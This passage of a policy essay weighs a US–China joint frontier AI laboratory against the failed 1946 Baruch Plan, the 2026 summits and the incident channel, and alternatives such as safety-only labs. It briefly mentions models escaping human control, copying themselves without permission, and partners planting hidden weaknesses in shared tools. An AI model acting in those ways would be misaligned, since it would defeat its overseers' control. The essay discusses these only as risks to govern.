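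According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States was rapidly demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it saw the bomb as its main deterrent. An American government that wanted the plan to succeed might have asked for much the same schedule, so insisting on keeping the bombs until the end isn't proof of bad faith.

There is stronger evidence that Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. This is a participant's recollection, but it fits the Soviet crash programme. In October 1946 another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that it would refuse inspection even if the United States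 stopped making bombs. One conversation recorded by one side isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that a generous first step would have saved the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better drafting and diplomacy would probably have made no difference. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if the two countries had been equally strong, had fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or had been far more worried about an arms race. They also mention another historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Their conclusion is convincing for Stalin's government, but it does not show that rivals can never share a dangerous technology.

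### What Zaidi and Dafoe learn from the failure

Some of the nine lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw are encouraging for supporters of a joint laboratory. Proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough. Scientists can shape those proposals, and public opinion can advance them. Hard-headed officials may support them for reasons of national interest, and that support may be essential.

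Support for international control can disappear quickly, because people back it for different reasons and some change their minds when negotiations stall or their own country's technology improves. Attempts at cooperation can also do damage, for instance by revealing secrets, offending allies or raising public hopes that a government can't meet. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments, distracted by domestic politics, mostly act without a clear plan, and that even a well-run negotiation may fail to find a workable scheme.

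Secrecy added to the confusion. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 bombs. The argument over the veto was also partly a misunderstanding. Wallace and Acheson saw that abolishing it would achieve little, because the other countries could take action or go to war without the Security Council's permission if one broke the treaty. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that it was hard for him to back down.

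American leaders also overestimated how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, and many officials agreed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's chief scientific advisers, were closer to the truth. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they had estimated in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. A similar mistake about AI could change a government's decision. In the earlier example, the leading country should join the laboratory if its chance of winning is 70%, but will prefer to race if it believes its chance is 90%.

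### From uranium to AI

A joint AI laboratory would face several of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan, but in different circumstances. The table compares the two cases and gives a judgement on whether each difference favours supporters or sceptics of a joint laboratory.

| Question | Atomic weapons in 1946 | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead? | The United States has bombs and the Soviet Union has none | American models lead by some months | Supporters, because the partners have similar things to trade |
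| Who gives up what first? | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium, and the United States keeps its bombs until the end | Nobody has agreed an order | Supporters, slightly, because countries can pool computing power in small steps |
| Can dangerous and civilian work be separated? | Partly, and both need uranium | Hardly, because one model can do both | Sceptics |
| What can inspectors see? | Mines and very large plants | Large data centres, but not hidden copies of weights | Sceptics |
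| Who owns the technology? | Governments | Mostly private companies | Sceptics, and companies that want a high price |
| Has the public seen the danger? | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | There has been no comparable disaster | Sceptics |

A lead of only a few months should make an equal bargain easier, but it would also make a schedule like Baruch's useless. If the United States withheld its best model until the end of a two-year transition, China would probably have built one as good by then. American negotiators would have to share valuable models near the beginning, when they had the least evidence that China was complying.

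The order of concessions matters most when a country can't take a concession back. The United States couldn't recover model weights or training methods after sharing them, and China couldn't make the location of a data centre secret again after American inspectors had learned it.

The partners could pair such concessions, so that the United States handed over an older model on the day China opened an agreed group of sites. Brundage's small, reciprocal steps would be easier to apply to chips than they would have been to a stock of seven bombs. They wouldn't work for weights, because a partial copy of a model has little use.

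Separating safe work from dangerous work was difficult even in 1946. The planners hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in a material that would make it unsuitable for bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report acknowledged that a determined country could remove the material, and Baruch told the commission that the public had overestimated the method. Later experience hasn't supported the idea. AI has no good equivalent of denatured fuel, since anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

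Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because they are essential and come from few suppliers. But commercial atomic power was still years away in 1946, so an international monopoly would have hurt few businesses, whereas an authority that took over every chip capable of dangerous work today would take over much of the computing industry.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe a basic conflict in arms control, in which the access that would reassure one country can expose the other to attack. For AI, this conflict is milder at the largest data centres, which satellites can already find, but it would be as severe as in 1946 at small hidden sites.

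Truman could propose to hand over bombs and plants because the government controlled them, but an American president who proposed to share a frontier model would first have to get it from the company that owned it. Baruch's plan left more of the mining and refining of uranium to private industry than the Acheson–Lilienthal report had. AI companies would have far more at stake than uranium companies did, and could lobby for similar concessions.

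Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI similarly stops being useful. If there is none, a member of a joint laboratory has more reason to cheat, but having no agreement is also worse. After the Baruch Plan failed, the two superpowers could fall back on deterrence, but AI rivals may have nothing as stable.

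The Acheson–Lilienthal report contains good arguments both for a joint laboratory and against Goldstein and Salib's version of one. Inspectors who worked alongside leading researchers would know better than a body that only polices limits what a new kind of secret project might look like. But the report's plan gave the Authority a monopoly, so any rival project would be a clear violation. Goldstein and Salib would let other developers continue, so inspectors would have to distinguish lawful competition from a government's secret attempt to get ahead. Barnard and colleagues thought safeguards were hopeless under those conditions. MAGIC, which would ban outside development, is much closer to their plan.

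### Reviving the plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is the group that most directly invokes the plan today. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* described it in July 2024 as an alliance of non-profits, later to include states, that would create a global federal organisation to manage AI. The association is also behind the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which proposed the $15 billion public laboratory. The Coalition's coordinator, Rufo Guerreschi, dates its formal launch to 18 December 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025).

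The Coalition wants to change how countries negotiate. Guerreschi says in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that a more effective and inclusive treaty-making process could avoid the failures of 1946. PauseAI, a campaign group that belongs to the Coalition, says in *CBPAI* that the aim is to adapt Baruch's principles to prevent vetoes and geopolitical tensions.

These changes don't address what went wrong in 1946. Ten of the commission's twelve members supported Baruch's proposals, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union did not. A rule against vetoes could stop a country from formally blocking a decision, but it couldn't make China or the United States open its data centres or settle who should take the first irreversible step.

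The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has since concentrated on Washington. Guerreschi describes a campaign aimed at about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead an AI treaty with China, and notes that Trump was born on the day Baruch gave his speech. On a later funding page, the Coalition describes Trump as the bottleneck because Xi Jinping has called for global AI governance since 2023. It reports raising $70,000 in total, so the campaign is still very small.

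Focusing on the two main powers makes more sense than collecting signatures from everyone else. But a leader's public support for international control is weak evidence of what they would accept. In October 1946 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control of atomic energy was necessary, while Soviet scientists were working on a bomb. Xi may be more sincere, but negotiators could find out only by asking for something he would be reluctant to give, such as access to undeclared chips.

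ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws a narrower lesson. It attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and suggests making it politically easier to do so. It treats the loss of sovereignty in arms control as largely symbolic, which understates the problem, because a survey of Soviet uranium could have helped American bombers find their targets. Its more convincing example is the later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited particular weapons without creating an international owner for them.

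Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. This fits the nuclear record, in which the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. But by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. If AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, countries that choose partial measures will have to agree on them much faster than they did for nuclear weapons.

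## Whether Washington or Beijing could accept a joint laboratory

Unlike American and Soviet diplomats in 1946, American and Chinese diplomats have no plan for shared development to debate. President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and their governments agreed to exchange views on its risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. But neither China's official statement in May nor the announcements both governments made in September mention building AI together.

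### Three summits and an incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without any (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

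Officials held the first new round of AI talks in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of wider trade negotiations in the United States. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

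*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, not specifically AI far beyond human ability.

The incident channel had few rules when the leaders announced it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that the negotiators ran short of time and left the details for November. It lists questions they would have to settle, such as what counts as a major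 risk, how quickly a country must report that a model has escaped control, and what happens if a country fails to report in time.

The American side also wanted to discuss testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a 10 November speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated over the channel in September. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for evaluating advanced models before release.

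Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters, Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimal" meant. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

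This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent was speaking in a television interview and did not explain what makes an operation "major" or how either country could check that the other was complying.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due in November. On 24 November, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

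The Chinese statement in May comes closer to joint development than any other official text. It says that the two countries need to "work together to promote the development and improve the governance of AI". This is ordinary diplomatic language. When the governments turned it into commitments four months later, they promised only to exchange views and report incidents. The table compares these promises with what a joint laboratory would require.

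| What a joint laboratory would need | What the two governments had agreed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared weights, methods and staff | Exchanges of views; Bessent also expected them to compare testing methods |
| Inspections to find secret projects | Warnings about AI incidents, with no public definition of an incident |
| Rules for military versions of the model | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account |
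| A division of computing power | Nothing, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting |
| An organisation with votes and a budget | A series of meetings |

### Who would run the cooperation

The two governments have not always sent the same kind of official to these talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier dialogue for the United States and treated it as a matter of national security. Beijing seemed to see it more as one of several subjects, like climate change, that could help stabilise relations. If Beijing still sees the talks this way, its willingness to hold them is only weak evidence that it would share technology.

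The 2026 talks began inside trade negotiations, with the Treasury secretary in a leading role. Trade officials are well placed to bargain over chips, but other agencies are responsible for testing frontier models and setting rules for their military use. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. A joint laboratory would need all of these agencies to cooperate for years, often against their own interests.

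Past experience supports modest arrangements. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides.

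China suspended even those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Two navies can manage without meeting for 20 months, but a joint laboratory whose partners stopped working together for that long would probably lose its place at the frontier. Each partner would then have a strong reason to continue alone with whatever it had learned.

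### What Washington would give up

The Trump administration regards America's lead in AI as protection, and a joint laboratory would deliberately give up that lead. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

Trump has been more willing to accept guardrails than to give up American leadership. At the September summit he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to keep the United States ahead. Berkowitz notes that he has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. By November he could accept minimal guardrails, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. A light rule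 that applied equally to both countries would not change the American lead. Trump's change of tone is therefore a good sign for safety talks but weak evidence about whether he would share a frontier model.

The United States may find its lead in chips harder to give up than its lead in models. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He is the official defending the controls, so he has an interest in saying they work. But if the White House believes him, a Chinese model as good as America's best would not persuade it that the two countries were equal, because the United States could still run many more copies.

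The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November. According to AsiaOne, the new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Washington would have to make an exception for a joint laboratory, even one in a neutral country such as Singapore.

The technology also belongs to companies. An administration that calls private laboratories its best defence against China would have to persuade, pay or force them to share their work with China. Other deals with Beijing are far easier to justify to voters. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is simpler to agree on than AI or chips, and could help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections. Farmers would notice new Chinese orders within a season, but the main benefit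 of a joint laboratory would be preventing a catastrophe or a war, and no politician could prove that it had done so.

American officers would lose some freedom too. The promise to keep a human involved still lets each army choose its own models, train them on secret data and decide what to use them for. If both armies built on the same base model, each would rely on a system its most likely opponent could study in full. Anyone with a model's weights can search for inputs that make it fail, and those inputs often work on fine-tuned versions as well. Each army would therefore want its own secret model for its most important work, which would break the parity the laboratory was meant to guarantee.

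Finally, the American government has spent the year accusing Chinese organisations of stealing the technology it would share in a joint laboratory. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused these organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American AI companies. Three security agencies made a similar charge against six named companies in September. In the days before the Shenzhen summit, the head of Nvidia resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe any secrets were compromised. On 24 November Caixin reported that Trump had congratulated the Nvidia chief on returning. If one suspected contact can force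 out the head of a chip company even briefly, the laboratory's managers would find it hard to recruit Americans to work every day beside engineers Beijing had selected.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* argues that strategic competition continues unchanged after the May summit, and that future contacts will be about managing tensions and limiting risks.

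### Why an American president might still agree

The best reason for a US administration to accept a joint laboratory is that the American lead, now some months, may soon be worth less. If officials came to believe that China would catch up anyway, or that nobody could safely use the systems American developers were about to build, they could trade the lead for lasting rights while it still gave them bargaining power. Those rights might include inspections of Chinese data centres, limits on military versions and a veto over dangerous training.

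Such a bargain would also show Washington what China can do. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value even ordinary safety talks for what they reveal about Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Officials in talks hear what the other side has chosen to present, whereas American engineers in a joint laboratory would see how their Chinese colleagues worked and might notice when some of the best were called home.

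But China would learn at least as much about American methods, and the United States could get some of the same information through intelligence gathering and model testing without revealing its own methods. So this reason would convince a president only if the American lead already looked fragile. Bessent's remark that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind suggests that the administration doesn't see it as fragile.

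Trump might approve a joint laboratory even if every agency opposed it, because he puts great weight on his relationship with Xi. According to Ng, he told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. But that relationship would be a poor basis for a lasting project. Trump's term ends in January 2029, possibly before the laboratory would have finished its first data centres, and his successor could cancel the arrangement.

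### What Beijing would gain

Under an equal partnership, China would get the best American models and methods, more computing power than it can now buy, and recognition as America's equal in AI. This looks like an excellent offer for a country that is some months behind and short of chips.

Chinese orders suggest that the chips may be less tempting than they look. Bessent said that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. Other explanations are possible, such as the licence conditions or a hope that Washington will eventually allow better chips. But if Bessent is right, China is already accepting slower progress to depend less on American suppliers, and a joint laboratory that ran on Nvidia chips would increase that dependence.

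Access to frontier models would benefit China most at the start, when it would close the gap with the United States, while the United States would be giving up its lead. If Chinese developers were about to catch up on their own, Beijing would gain much less from joining and would have less reason to accept inspections in return.

China has another way to gain status. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread access to AI, especially among developing countries. In Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a foreign reporter refers in a question to China's recently founded international AI cooperation organization. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

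In an organisation based in Shanghai, China can be the country that others come to for technology, and it doesn't have to show its best models to the United States. In a joint laboratory it would be one of two equal partners at best, and under Forethought's voting rules it would have a minority stake and no veto.

### What Beijing would risk

Dependence on the host country is the most serious risk. If the United States hosted the laboratory, an American official could cut off China's access by letter, as the Commerce Department did in June to foreign users of two Anthropic models. The restrictions of 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, will have reminded Beijing that Washington can tighten its controls in the same week as friendly talks.

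Putting half of the machines in China would reduce this risk but not remove it. The Chinese site would still need spare parts, software updates and new generations of chips. If Washington stopped supplying them, the site might keep running its existing model but would gradually fall behind. Using Huawei chips there would solve that problem, but the machines would be slower, which would lead to an argument about whether computing power had been divided equally.

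Inspection would be almost as hard to accept. To show that it had no secret project, China would have to let foreigners count its chips and enter its chip factories. Chinese officials can read in the press that former American officials value AI talks partly as a source of information about China's weaknesses. They could reasonably expect inspectors to gather more such information, and to tell the people who write the export controls what they learned about the factories.

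The Communist Party also controls what models may produce. Under rules in force since August 2023, AI services for the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that incites people to subvert the state. A model trained jointly with Americans would start without those limits. This is probably the easiest of Beijing's problems to solve. The rules apply to services for the public and leave room for research, and the partners could adapt a Chinese version before release, as Chinese companies already do with their models.

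Some people in China suspect that American interest in AI safety is meant to hold their country back. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. They expected Washington to tighten its restrictions whatever the talks produced, and thought this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. American officials would dispute that they asked for talks out of fear, but Washington did tighten its restrictions in November.

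The strength of this suspicion depends on the design. If an agreement stopped all outside development while the United States was ahead, and Americans ran the only permitted laboratory, China could be stuck in second place. Goldstein and Salib's plan would instead give China the same model and an equal share of inference compute. Beijing would then worry less about the terms than about whether the United States would keep to them after Chinese companies had given up their independent projects.

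### Official policy and expert opinion in China

China officially favours broad international arrangements. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the new dialogue with Washington reflected the narrow American focus on safety and early warnings, and asked whether China was changing its policy. Sputnik reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

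The ministry also objects to AI blocs. Asked in November about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common property of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026).

A laboratory that belonged only to the United States and China would conflict with China's stated opposition to exclusive groups. Beijing might still accept one, since governments often make exceptions to their principles when they are offered good terms. But its statements suggest that it would find it easier to defend a project that other countries could join, ideally with some connection to the United Nations. MAGIC, which every country could join, is closer to China's declared policy than a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek.

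Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have become stronger. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Editors at Qiushi would not print such a warning against the leadership's wishes, but an essay in the journal is not a government decision.

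*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on earlier official statements, including Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 speech at Davos and Xi's address to the Shanghai conference in July. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, chose these statements because they were encouraging. They support the view that Chinese leaders take the risks seriously, but are much weaker evidence of what those leaders would give up to reduce them.

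Chinese scholars have more freedom to suggest particular kinds of cooperation, and those at Tsinghua mostly favour narrow ones. Xiao wants practical safety work to go on alongside competition. A paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy gives two reasons for keeping channels open. One government might mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other, and small groups might use AI to obtain biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. The two countries can address both dangers without building a model together, by explaining incidents over the telephone and testing their own models for biological risks.

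One Tsinghua scholar has called a sweeping framework for US–China cooperation on AI "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises, agreed definitions and exchanges about safety testing instead. If a sympathetic expert in Beijing thinks a broad agreement is out of reach, a shared frontier laboratory must seem even less likely.

Others are more hopeful. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising after the May summit. Yuyuan Tantian found people on both sides more optimistic in the autumn than a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that California could go first if the federal government was slow. California could discuss safety standards with Chinese officials, but it has no power to license exports of chips or model weights. Fudan and Yuyuan Tantian were also discussing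 cooperation in general rather than a joint laboratory.

### What could change their minds

A severe accident is the most obvious event that might make both governments reconsider, but it would help only if they agreed on what had happened. Suppose an AI system damaged hospitals and banks in both countries. If investigators traced it to a Chinese model, many Americans would call it an attack, and Washington would probably cut China off from chips altogether. If they traced it to an American model, Beijing might conclude that it should never depend on an American laboratory. An accident would do the most to bring the two countries together if both could quickly see that nobody had intended it, which is a good reason to have a working incident channel before one happens.

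A joint laboratory would be an unusual response even to an AI accident. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention to warn each other of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The joint fusion research that became ITER predated Chernobyl. Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed it at a summit in November 1985.

Near parity might matter more to Washington, because a government that can no longer expect to win has less to lose by sharing. But parity is hard to prove because both countries keep their best models private. American officials can compare unreleased American models with publicly available Chinese ones, and will tend to overestimate their lead. Chinese officials who compare their own unreleased models with public American ones will tend to underestimate how far behind they are. To correct these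 errors, each government would have to let the other test its unreleased models, and the country that was ahead would be reluctant to do so.

Parity would also make Beijing less interested in American models, because its own would be as good. The remaining motive would be to avoid a dangerous race. In the earlier payoff example, two evenly matched countries each gain 19 points by building together, 12 of them from the lower risk of catastrophe. If neither government believed in that risk, or if neither expected the laboratory to reduce it, most of the gain would disappear.

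A shared belief that people could lose control of AI is therefore the most important condition, and both governments' public statements have moved towards it. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, Qiushi has published a warning about human survival, and Bessent talks of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Yet Bessent also wants American laboratories to stay ahead, and evidently sees no contradiction between the two aims. Many people in both capitals may believe that AI is dangerous mainly in the hands of the other country, which would give them a reason to race.

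Even governments that feared losing control of AI might not want a joint laboratory. A government that thinks the next model could escape has good reason to stop building it and little reason to give a rival a copy. A joint laboratory is the natural choice only if both governments are frightened enough to give up their independence but still want stronger AI soon, and each doubts that the other would respect a limit on training.

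Those conditions are unlikely to all be met. As a rough guess, there is a 30% chance that both governments come to fear a loss of control within the next few years, a 10% chance that they then prefer building together to limiting development, and a 50% chance that they can then agree on terms and carry them out. Together, these give a 1.5% chance of a joint laboratory. Doubling the first two figures would raise it to 6%. The second figure is low because limiting development would require much less of either country than building together.

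The first signs of a change would probably be small. The two governments might publish a list of incidents they must report, or one might let the other's experts test a model before release. Washington might exempt a jointly run data centre from its chip controls, or Beijing might invite foreign inspectors to a chip factory. The last two steps would mean more than another summit statement, because each government would be giving up something it had spent years protecting.

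## Smaller shared laboratories and coalitions without China

Governments that won't accept a full joint laboratory could share a laboratory that studies only safety, build frontier models with allies but without China, or set up an agency that inspects AI developers but builds nothing itself.

### A laboratory for safety research only

The members of a safety laboratory would not have to divide the profits from a frontier model, agree on military versions or give each other the weights of their best models. But the laboratory could not guarantee parity between the United States and China, so each would still fear the other's next model.

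According to Chatham House, such a laboratory would need its own data centres, stable public funding and staff to manage its relations with companies and governments. It would also need special access to the companies' newest models and training data. Unlike CERN, which owns the accelerators its physicists use, a safety laboratory would depend on private companies for the models it studied.

That dependence would cause several problems. Companies learn about faults in their models before disclosing them, and may never disclose some, so the laboratory would often learn of them late. Good researchers might prefer to work at a company, close to the newest models. Companies could also influence the laboratory's work by deciding what it could see. Chatham House warns that some tests might require the laboratory to copy a model, which would give thieves another place to steal it from.

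Access would be harder still with China as a member. OpenAI would have to let researchers chosen by Beijing probe its newest model, which the Commerce Department could forbid. The laboratory could avoid this problem by studying models whose weights anyone can download, since US export controls exempt published information. Some research on how models work internally may not need the latest models. But findings about downloadable models may not hold for the much stronger ones that companies keep private, which are the ones governments worry about most.

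### What rivals can safely study together

Sharing safety research can be risky too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help one country more than the other, reveal national secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden weakness in shared tools.

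Some safety methods also make models more useful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Testing can have the same effect. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers look for ways to get the best performance out of it. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A country that shared its best testing techniques might therefore help its rival build a better model.

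The table gives examples from the four research areas that Bucknall and colleagues compare.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Difficulty of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat, or learns about a data centre's security | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country pushes for standards that favour its own companies | Lower |
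| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to develop harmful systems | Higher |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | Tests reveal national defences or ways to improve a model | Higher |

Verification is a good subject for rivals to research together because a tool that measures computing power does not improve the model being trained. Both countries would also be more likely to trust a tool they had built together. To guard against hidden flaws, they could publish the code and pay outsiders to find mistakes in it. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. It let members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

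Tests of dangerous abilities are much riskier to share than tests for false or biased answers. To judge whether a model could disable a power grid, testers may need to know how the grid's defences work. Someone developing a cyberweapon could also use a reliable test to check whether the latest version was an improvement. Bessent's plan to compare methods of evaluating advanced models in the official US–China dialogue therefore falls in one of the harder areas for cooperation, and negotiators would have to choose the tests carefully.

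Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation but not how much good it would do, and the safest subjects to cooperate on may not be the most useful. For example, the United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident without making any model safer.

A shared research cluster is the closest thing in their paper to a joint safety laboratory. Its members would jointly build and run computers for experiments too large for most universities, and could test verification tools on each other's work. A partner might still misuse the machines, but the others would be more likely to notice than if it used its own. The cluster would also be a cheaper way to test cooperation before building a frontier laboratory. If Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on who may inspect a few thousand shared chips, they probably couldn't agree on inspections for a laboratory with hundreds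 of thousands.

### Joint research that already takes place

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner in American research on AI safety, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year in their figures. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Collaboration may have fallen since then because political relations have worsened.

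Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers worldwide adopted the design, and supporters of a joint laboratory can cite it as a benefit of such work. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and opponents can cite what China's AI industry gained from the laboratory.

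The US and Chinese governments have done much less together. Both took part, along with 28 other countries, the EU and the UN, in an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version came out in May 2024. The report reviewed existing research, so no country had to reveal secrets to contribute.

Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology without a joint institution. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. An AI equivalent might be a reliable way to stop a model from copying itself without permission. If an American company invented one, the United States could give it to China without sharing the model's weights.

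### A frontier project for middle powers

Countries could instead build frontier models together without China. Allies would find it much easier to vet each other's staff, license exports and trust each other with model weights. But such a project would do nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It doesn't name the members. Its 29 authors include people from institutions in Europe, Canada and South Korea, and a former scientific adviser to India's government. Most of the computing power the plan relies on is in the EU.

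The purpose is independence from American and Chinese models. A country that relies on these models could suddenly lose access to them, while one that avoids them could fall behind economically and militarily. Such a loss of access occurred seven months later, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

The partnership would start far behind in computing power. The *Blueprint* counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. It projects that five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, will close some of the gap by 2027.

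That date now looks too optimistic. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU did not open bidding until July 2026, with about €1 billion of the €30 billion committed. The chips would still be American, so Washington could delay a project meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about talent. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who left their home countries long ago for American companies, and it doesn't measure how many researchers would move.

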